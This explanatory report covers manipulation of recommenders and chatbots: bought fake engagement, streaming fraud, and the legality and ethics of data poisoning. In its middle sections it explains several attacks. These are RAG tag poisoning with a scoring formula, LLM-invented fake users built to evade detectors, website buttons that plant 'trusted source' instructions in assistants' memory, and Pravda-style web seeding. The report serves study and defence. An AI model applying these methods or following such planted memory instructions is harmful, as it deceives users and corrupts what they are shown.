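Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty of studying a real campaign by buying fake activity for their own posts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has done this regularly since 2019. For its latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) used 28 fake accounts to publish 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025.

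Researchers spent €252 and received about 38,000 likes, 28,000 views, 18,000 comments and 16,000 shares from some 30,000 fake accounts. They then checked how much of this activity the platforms removed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Purchased engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
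| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The researchers give two different figures for the engagement that remained on TikTok, but both are lower than in 2024, when almost all of it remained. The average share of fake accounts removed across the platforms rose from about 13 percent in 2024 to 50 percent.

A platform can remove an account but leave its likes in place. This happened on VKontakte, a Russian social network, and it would explain why all the engagement on Bluesky survived although more than half of the accounts were gone. A ranking based on the number of likes would then still include the fake ones.

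Removal may also come too late. About three quarters of the purchased engagement arrived within three days, but the researchers measured what remained after four weeks. The fake trends in Turkey took only minutes. If a ranking gives most weight to a post's first hours, deleting the likes a month later will correct the count but won't reduce the audience the post has already reached.

No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported. TikTok did remove the fake activity from a sample of posts that the researchers sent it, but left similar activity on the other posts. This suggests that it could recognise the activity but was not finding it routinely.

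These experiments measure how much fake engagement stays up, not whether it attracts real viewers. A post with 100 purchased likes would count as successfully manipulated even if no real person saw it. To measure reach, the researchers would need to take pairs of similar posts, buy engagement for one post in each pair, and count the genuine views of both.

The researchers also got views more directly, by advertising from fake accounts. They spent €130 and got 206,234 views but only 200 likes. The platforms distributed these posts because the researchers paid them to, so the researchers didn't have to deceive a recommender. A propagandist might find this harder, because TikTok bans political advertising and a platform's reviewers could be more likely to reject a political message than the harmless ones in the experiment.

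The accounts that delivered the engagement mostly spread cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, but some of them also promoted political content on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok that praised China's armed forces. The researchers couldn't tell who had paid for this, or whether anybody had.

Newer fake accounts may not need the recommender. The security company Cyabra, which contributed to the study, found that they increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers, as the Romanian accounts had done. Someone who reads such a post may see the comment even if the algorithm has not promoted it. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles in the online discussion and classified 22 percent as fake.

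### Fraudulent music streams

People also fake activity on music streaming services, but they do it for money and don't need an audience. A fraudster can upload songs, have automated accounts play them and collect royalties. According to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*, up to 85 percent of the plays of fully AI-generated songs on the French service Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with about 8 percent of all plays.

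AI-generated songs still accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of all plays. Even at the top of both ranges, fraudulent plays of these songs would have made up about 2.6 percent of all plays, or a third of the fraud on Deezer, so most of the fraud involved other music. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated songs a day, 44 percent of its new music, and still classified 85 percent of their plays as fraudulent. These figures come from Deezer's own detection system, so they leave out any fraud it missed.

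Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer had already removed the songs from its automated and curated playlists to find out how many people chose them for themselves. The company found that about 70 percent of the plays were fraudulent, so the fraud evidently continued after Deezer stopped recommending the songs.

A fraudster on Deezer only needs to raise the play count that determines royalties, and Deezer can respond by not paying for those plays. A political campaign gains little from a million fake views and no real ones, unless the number itself impresses people. A large amount of fake activity on a platform is therefore not enough to show that its recommender has been successfully manipulated.

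### Audits that measure recommendations

Researchers can study recommendations more directly by using test accounts, often called sock puppets, to watch videos according to fixed rules and recording what the platform shows next. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports one such audit. Another audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), found the partisan imbalance described in its title. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) examines how recommendations on divisive subjects change as TikTok adapts to a user.

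An imbalance doesn't show that anyone manipulated the recommender. Republican videos might have been more numerous or more popular with real viewers, or TikTok's ranking might have favoured them for some other reason. Measuring the effect of coordination requires comparing recommendations with and without it, as Yang, Gong and Cai did in 2017 when they added fake co-views to real websites. Doing this with political videos during an election would be hard to justify. TikTok could make a similar comparison by rerunning its ranking on its own records without the accounts it had removed.

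Outside researchers have less data to work with. Romanian intelligence noted that TikTok's official research tool provides less data than people can collect from its public pages. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. Researchers who want to know how TikTok treats a candidate would therefore need to have test accounts running before the campaign starts, but most of the investigations in Romania began after Georgescu had won.

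## What changes when a language model makes the recommendations?

Many people now ask a chatbot what to buy, watch or believe, and some recommenders use a language model to choose or rank their suggestions. Because these systems read text, an outsider can influence them by writing, without faking any views.

Many recommenders that use language models rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a request arrives, a program searches a catalogue or the web for related text and gives it to the language model, which bases its answer on that text. False text in either source can therefore change the answer even though the model's parameters stay the same.

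| What the attacker supplies | Does it alter training data? | How the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading item description or tag | Not if the system only searches the text | Correct the text |
| A web page for the chatbot to find | Not at first, but a later model may train on it | Drop the page from search results |
| An instruction in the assistant's memory | No | Delete the memory |
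| Fake users' ratings and reviews | Yes | Remove them and retrain |

### Altered tags

In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) altered the tags on films in a small MovieLens dataset, with 365 users and 3,079 films, to try to make a recommender show obscure films more often and popular ones less. The recommender turned each film's text into a vector, averaged the vectors of the films a person had watched, and retrieved the films nearest to that average. A language model then reordered the list.

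To make a popular film look obscure, the attacker picks tags that are common among obscure films but still suit this one. The score of tag $t$ for film $i$ is roughly

$$A'(t,i) = \log\left(\frac{P(t \mid \text{obscure})}{P(t \mid \text{popular})}\right)\cdot s(t,i)$$

where $s(t,i)$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the tag and the film. With natural logarithms, a tag that is eight times as common among obscure films and has a similarity of 0.5 scores about 1.0. A tag that is 20 times as common but has a similarity of only 0.1 scores 0.3, so the attacker would choose the first.

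The researchers chose tags for each film either from similar films or from one pool for the whole dataset. About 70 percent of the films had no tags, so they also repeated the test after GPT-3.5 had written a description of every film and a program had extracted tags from the descriptions. The table gives the hit rate, which measures how often the recommendations matched people's real choices, after the researchers changed one tag per film and before the language model reordered the list.

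| Films | No attack | Tags chosen for each film | Tags from one pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, original text | 32.3% | 30.2% | 40.1% |
| Obscure, original text | 9.1% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Popular, with generated descriptions | 37.5% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Obscure, with generated descriptions | 9.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The attack could demote popular films but failed to promote obscure ones, whose hit rate fell in every case. With the original text, tags from one pool helped the popular films, probably because the shared tags made those films more alike, so the system recommended more of them to people who had already watched some.

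Some of these differences are tiny. The percentages for popular films are consistent with a test of 192 cases, and if so, the drop from 32.3 to 30.2 percent is a change of only four cases. Nazary and colleagues call the generated descriptions a partial defence because films of middling popularity did better with them, but popular films lost far more with the descriptions than without them.

The failure to promote obscure items matters most for a propagandist with an unknown clip. But the test changed only tags, and someone who posts a clip can write its whole description. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that careful rewording of item text can change recommendations.

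### Fake users with personalities

A language model can also improve on the classic fake profile, which rates items by a fixed formula. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent4SR, a program that uses GPT-4o-mini to invent fake users. Given an item to promote, such as a large computer screen, the program prompts the model to describe a person who would love it, including their age, job, interests and habits. A second prompt checks that this person would want the screen.

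Each fake user gives the screen the top rating, then browses other products in batches, picks some that suit its personality, and rates and reviews them. It looks up its earlier reviews to keep its opinions consistent. Its reviews of the other products mention features they share with the screen. For example, a review of a games controller calls it a "peripheral device" and praises how immersive it is. A recommender that learns from reviews may then associate the screen with people who like the controller.

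Gu and colleagues tested this on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies, adding one fake user for every 20 real ones. The table shows how often, in percent, the promoted item appeared in a user's top ten recommendations, with the best result from the simpler attacks in brackets. The last row shows the rate expected from ten randomly chosen products.

| Recommender | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
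|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, matrix factorisation | 18.9 (18.9) | 6.2 (3.2) | 9.3 (11.6) |
| Ratings only, neural network | 5.5 (4.4) | 2.3 (1.4) | 18.9 (15.8) |
| Ratings and reviews, combined early | 1.1 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) | 2.7 (2.3) |
| Ratings and reviews, combined late | 0.6 (0.6) | 0.3 (0.3) | 2.1 (2.1) |
| Random choice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Agent4SR usually beat the simpler attacks, but often only slightly. Against recommenders that use reviews, where a language model ought to help most, it did hardly better than chance on car products and pet supplies. Its reviews helped somewhat on books, where leaving them out lowered the hit rate from 1.1 to 0.7 percent.

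The clearer advantage is in avoiding detection. Agent4SR's fake users were harder for two detectors to identify than those from any other attack tested. Both detectors relied on ratings, however, and Gu and colleagues didn't test whether a platform could recognise the machine-written reviews. Giving a fake user a more convincing personality also doesn't hide where its account was opened.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

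Some companies try to influence one person's assistant at a time, using a button on their website marked "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's chatbot with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company months later, when the user has forgotten the button.

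Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 such requests from 31 companies, which its researchers found in 60 days of email traffic. All came from real businesses, including health and finance sites and a security vendor. Free software makes the buttons easy to add. The report describes no political campaign, though a propagandist could use the same button to recommend a news site.

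Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how often they changed a recommendation. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several earlier tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. A planted memory affects only the person who clicked, who can delete it if they think to look, while a false page in search results can reach everyone who asks about the subject.

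### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be the largest known attempt to do this. Its websites copy pro-Russian material and translate it into dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

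*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The Moscow-based network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48 percent of answers. NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the subject, since four days after publishing the audit it launched a service to protect AI companies from such propaganda (NewsGuard, 2025).

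*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent (34 answers) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, four used the link to support the false claim, and most of the others presented the claim as unverified or disputed.

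The researchers attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from equally specific questions that the researchers based on Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions about well-known falsehoods produced no links. The researchers argue that if the network had groomed the chatbots successfully, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

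They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for judging answers, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as false. The last point is hard to check. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't see how it decided what belonged there.

The two explanations are compatible. When a propagandist invents a story, nobody else has covered it, so every new fabrication starts in a data void. Lawfare makes a similar point about false stories that spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which members of a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. No newspaper would have thought to deny this beforehand. Alyukov and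 colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates popular and obscure stories alike.

### Later tests

Later studies report rates from a few percent to about 70 percent, largely because their questions differed. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes another NewsGuard audit. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on the British think tank Demos's study of a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately asked about claims that only sites close to the Kremlin had covered.

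| Test | Chatbots | What it asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four | Well-known and obscure false claims | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | New pro-Russian falsehoods, in ordinary users' words | 15% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five | Stories from Prigozhin's group | 16.6% |
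| GDI, October 2026 | Claude and Mistral | Known data voids | 70% and 71% |

GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 percent and about 34 percent. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village. Some answers were yes, and others were that there was no evidence.

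The 15 percent for Claude means that three answers out of 20 contained false information, compared with three out of 45 a year earlier. NewsGuard calls this a sharp deterioration, but chance could explain much of the difference. Demos analyzed 3,000 answers, but OpenAI objected that the study used a retired model that had been available only to developers.

Chatbots also repeat many falsehoods that have nothing to do with Russia. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims on various news topics more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The March 2025 test used different claims and some different chatbots, but the similar rates suggest that much of its 33 percent came from a general tendency to repeat falsehoods and not from the millions of Pravda articles.

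In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 18 percent of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but linked to the Pravda network only twice. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots named Pravda as a source for two of 30 questions in a test by the German broadcaster NDR.

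The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* used the 18 percent rate to estimate that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. Two thirds of the questions behind that rate were slanted, and neutral questions would lower the estimate to about 308,000. The estimate also counts answers that cite a Russian source only to contradict it. But it assumes people who use chatbots for news do so just once a month, which is surely too low.

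### Search results or training data?

Most of these tests can't show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it while answering. A link to a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot searched the web. A model that learned the claim in training could repeat it without naming a source, so counting links would miss those cases. Researchers could ask the same model the same questions with web search turned off, but none of these studies reports doing so.

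Miller (2026), who worked on the Demos study, says in *AI Manipulation* that the study concerns what chatbots retrieve, not their training data. He argues that the sites in the study were set up for machines, since 98 percent of the pages examined let AI crawlers copy all their text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* replies that the study doesn't establish deliberate rigging. Ordinary sites that want visitors also let crawlers in, so the figure means little without a comparison to them.

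Developers can block known sites from search results, but the same claims may still appear in a chatbot's answers. The Decoder reported that when Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, those sites turned up for only one of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before. Coverage that links to the network may even help it, because search engines tend to rank a page higher when other pages link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes.

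At least one developer has also removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from a model's training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes. Training text does seem to affect how well a model resists disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that share a base but were fine-tuned differently, and the one adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian. But nobody planted that weakness, and the 250-document study used rare trigger phrases, not news stories. No one has yet shown publicly that Pravda's articles changed what any model learned.

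### AI-run personas

Some researchers fear that propagandists will soon run thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and opinions, that adapt to the people they talk to and coordinate without human help. The parts of such a system exist. For example, Agent4SR's fake users have personalities and memories, although each works alone and they have only acted in a simulation.

Many models will also write the material. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* tested how readily they produce misinformation. Claude 4 Sonnet produced it in about 6 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 17 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71 percent, and an open model with its safety training removed in 80 percent. Because a propagandist needs only one model that complies, other models' refusals offer little protection.

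Propagandists already use AI for simpler work. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that had used ChatGPT to write content for influence campaigns. According to Volný, the EU's diplomatic service found AI in 27 percent of the foreign manipulation cases it recorded in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. That figure covers any use of AI, so it doesn't distinguish campaigns that translate posts with a chatbot from those that let AI run their accounts.

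Language models could still make coordinated accounts harder to catch. Turkey's fake trends were exposed by the random dictionary words in their posts. A language model could have written hundreds of plausible posts instead, but it couldn't have hidden their timing or deletion. No public case shows autonomous personas changing what a live recommender promotes.

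## Is poisoning lawful, and can it be justified?

No court in the US, the UK or the EU appears to have ruled on whether an artist may publish pictures designed to poison an image generator. Hacking laws fit someone who sends fake views to a platform better than someone who posts altered drawings on her own website. EU law mostly regulates the companies whose systems people poison. The moral case for artists is strongest when they alter only their own work and would be satisfied if companies didn't use it.

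### US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorization. An illustrator who posts a drawing on her own website doesn't access an AI company's computers, so this offence is unlikely to apply to her. People with accounts on a service used to face a greater risk, because some courts treated a breach of the terms of service as exceeding authorization.

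In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly, and it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Kilovaty explains in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that the question is now whether a person got past a technological barrier to reach a part of the system that was closed to them. Someone who runs fake accounts usually doesn't have to, since platforms let anyone sign up and click. The Court left open whether a rule in a contract could also count as a barrier.

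Another part of the Act poses a greater legal risk to poisoners. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Courts have treated almost any computer connected to the internet as protected. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

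In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning likely breaks this rule, but they were considering users of an online service that learns from them, such as the people who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist comments. Some of the same researchers had been more cautious in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018). They wrote that poisoning "could plausibly" violate the Act, but asked at what point a system like Tay, which is meant to learn from the public, counts as damaged.

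The illustrator's case is less clear than either of these, because her website sends the drawing only when the company's scraper requests it. A prosecutor could argue that she caused the transmission, since she posted the file expecting scrapers to take it. Her lawyer could reply that the company chose to copy the drawing and train on it. Her intent to cause damage would be easier to prove if she had used Nightshade rather than only Glaze.

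A company that sued an artist would also have to show a certain kind of harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a model counts, so a ruined training run would easily qualify. Proving that she caused the loss would be harder. If corrupting a common word takes 4,800 poisoned pictures, an artist who posted 20 supplied about 0.4 percent of them. Artists who agree to attack the same word are more likely to succeed, but they take a greater legal risk because the Act also punishes conspiracy. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally ten years if the damage causes a loss of $5,000 or another listed harm, and one year otherwise.

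Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) says would probably cover many AI attacks that cause financial losses, even if the CFAA doesn't. Wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception, which describes someone who fakes plays to collect royalties much better than an artist who wants companies to stop copying her work. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. This should help researchers who test a platform's defences, but not an artist who hopes to do real damage.

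### UK hacking law

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to do something to a computer that you know is unauthorised, if you intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer hasn't consented to it. The maximum sentence is ten years.

In the closest case, a 16-year-old named David Lennon used a program in 2004 to send about five million emails to a company that had fired him. A judge threw out the case because the company had set up its servers to receive emails. The High Court reversed that decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). It held that someone who runs a mail server consents to ordinary emails but not to emails sent to disrupt the system, just as a householder doesn't consent to strangers choking the letter box with rubbish. The court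 suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had requested permission first.

A person with 300 fake accounts would do badly on this test, because no platform would agree to receive clicks from them. The court also found that the company hadn't consented to malicious emails disguised as messages from its human resources manager, and fake accounts involve a similar pretence.

The illustrator would also expect a company to refuse if she asked to put a poisoned drawing in its training data. But Lennon sent his emails to the company he targeted, whereas the illustrator posts the drawing on her own website and the company's scraper collects it, perhaps after she has told the company not to scrape the site. A court might decide that she has done nothing to the company's computer. It could also decide that she has, because the Act covers people who cause an act as well as those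 who do it themselves.

If publishing poisoned pictures were an offence, the people who make poisoning tools could also be liable. Section 3A of the Act could apply to anyone who supplied a program believing that others were likely to use it to commit that offence, and the maximum sentence is two years.

### Terms of service

An artist who posts only on her own website has usually made no contract with the companies that scrape it. If she uploads her work to a platform that trains its own generator, she has probably agreed to terms of service, which often forbid users to interfere with the service. Even if *Van Buren* makes a breach unlikely to be a crime in the US, the company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. People who run fake accounts face the same risks with each account, because they accept the terms whenever they open one.

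### Duties under EU law

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an article by three academics at Monash University in Australia, notes that the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. This requirement, in Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Their developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

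Most image generators and social media recommenders aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must provide adequate cybersecurity, but the article requiring this doesn't mention poisoning. The Act also sets no penalty for people who poison data. In *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper therefore treats poisoning as a problem for companies to settle in their contracts. It advises buyers of AI to ask for guarantees about the training data and to agree in advance who will pay if the system causes harm.

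For recommenders, the more important law is the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, including the effect of fake accounts and automated activity. They must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks, for example by changing the recommender. The Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election rests on these duties. A platform can therefore break the law by preparing poorly for someone else's campaign, but it doesn't have to stop every campaign.

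The Digital Services Act also protects users whom a platform wrongly accuses. If a platform decides that a post broke its rules and removes it or shows it to fewer people, the platform must generally explain why and let the user complain. This matters to fan clubs and political volunteers, whose coordinated activity can look much like that of bots.

### The case for artists

Many supporters of poisoning see it as self-defence. Mihai writes in *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI* that artists have few other ways to protect their work. Ben Zhao, who helped develop Nightshade, regards it as a more aggressive form of copyright protection, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

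Self-defence usually has to be necessary, and artists can argue that the alternatives are weak. Under an opt-out system, a company may train on any work whose owner hasn't objected. Rasin (2025) calls such systems "an empty promise to creators". Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, points out that OpenAI's opt-out form removes pictures only from future datasets, and that artists have to know the form exists to use it. Companies can also ignore an opt-out without artists finding out.

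This argument has become somewhat weaker in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine them for breaches from August 2026. But an illustrator won't be able to tell from a summary whether her own drawings are in the data, so she still depends on a regulator to find out.

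Artists can also withhold their work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, calls this a data strike and gives the example of fan fiction writers who took down their stories. A strike deceives nobody and harms no model, but an illustrator who finds her customers online may lose too much income by withholding her work.

The Monash academics defend poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought breaking the law could help stabilise a constitutional system, and argue that poisoning may be justified if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) also presents poisoning as a response to the exploitation of data, but rejects vigilantism and recommends only nonviolent resistance.

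Poisoning fits Rawls's idea of civil disobedience only in part. He meant people who openly break a law to persuade their fellow citizens and accept the consequences. A perturbation is hidden by design, and most artists who use one probably don't want to be sued. The Monash academics also compare poisoning to sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls, which seems closer. That comparison also shows what is wrong with the tactic, because the salt affects the guests and may not affect the hotel's owner. If publishing altered pictures turns out to be legal, it isn't civil disobedience, and artists don't need that defence.

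### Harm to other people

The Monash academics concede that poisoning could hurt people who trust AI too much. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* raises the same problem but replies that AI companies are responsible for the accuracy of their models. This reply is reasonable when a company has ignored an artist's refusal, but it doesn't help users, who had no say in what the company copied.

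The harm to users depends on what the poison does. Someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat will notice and try again. Errors in text and code are more dangerous because people may act on them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) mentions a service called Poison Fountain that feeds scrapers text and code with deliberate errors. An artist who alters her own drawings can say she is defending her work, but that argument doesn't justify publishing faulty code that somebody may run.

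False captions harm people before anyone trains a model. Blind visitors to a website rely on alt text, which their software reads aloud, so an artist who labels her drawing of a dog as a cat to corrupt scraped training data also misleads them. Nightshade avoids this because the caption stays true. Adversarial mislabelling works best against machine-written captions, but it is also the most harmful method for blind people who use apps that describe pictures with a captioning model. Even if the artist writes honest alt text, the altered picture may cause the app to describe it wrongly.

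Poison can also spoil public datasets for researchers who had no part in a company's decision to scrape. An artist could reply that the researchers copied her work without permission too. But a university group that studies bias in image generators does her much less harm than a company that sells pictures in her style, and it may have less money to detect poison. A published list of poisoned pictures would let researchers avoid them, but companies could use it too.

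Artists may trust Glaze and Nightshade too much. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* raises the concern that artists treat the tools as permanent protection. Developers can partly address this by being open about the tools' limits. The time artists lose is a more certain drawback. An illustrator told Scientific American that treating one picture can take hours.

All this harm remains hypothetical until someone shows that artists have damaged a public generator, and so does most of the benefit, apart from any deterrent effect. Artists can't defend poisoning as both too weak to hurt users and strong enough to make companies change.

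### How artists differ from propagandists

Whether poisoning is wrong depends on more than the method. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes Silverer, a tool that alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material. Silverer relies on small changes to pictures, as Glaze does, but few people would object to this use.

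Consent distinguishes artists from propagandists more clearly. A scraper takes an illustrator's drawing without asking her, while someone who runs fake accounts has agreed to a platform's rules and then breaks them. But the users of a poisoned generator haven't consented to the poisoning either, so an artist can't justify it by her own lack of consent alone.

A better test is whether the poisoner would still get what he or she wants if everyone knew about the poison. If the illustrator labels every altered drawing, companies will probably skip those drawings. That is fine with her if she only wants to keep her work out of their models, but not if she wants to punish them. A propagandist who labelled his fake accounts would gain nothing, because the campaign works only if the platform or its users mistake them for real people.

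The illustrator wants to affect a company that copied her work, and any harm to users is a side effect, whereas propagandists want to change what users see and believe. This difference remains even when the propagandist has a good cause. Someone who uses fake accounts to spread a true health warning still deceives people about how many others support it, though the deception may do little harm.

These differences can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a political group takes thousands of photographs of a rival candidate and publishes them on its own websites, altered so that image generators learn to draw her drunk. Like the illustrator, the group owns its pictures, and the AI companies copy them without permission. But the candidate has taken nothing from the group, and voters who ask for a picture of her get a false one that they may believe. The group's poisoning is therefore propaganda,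 even though it broke no agreement with the companies and altered only its own pictures.

It would be different if the candidate's staff altered her official photographs so that generators couldn't draw her recognisably. That would protect her from fake pictures without misleading voters. But she has a weaker claim to this protection than a private person, because cartoonists and critics have good reasons to make pictures of politicians, and the alterations would make that harder too.
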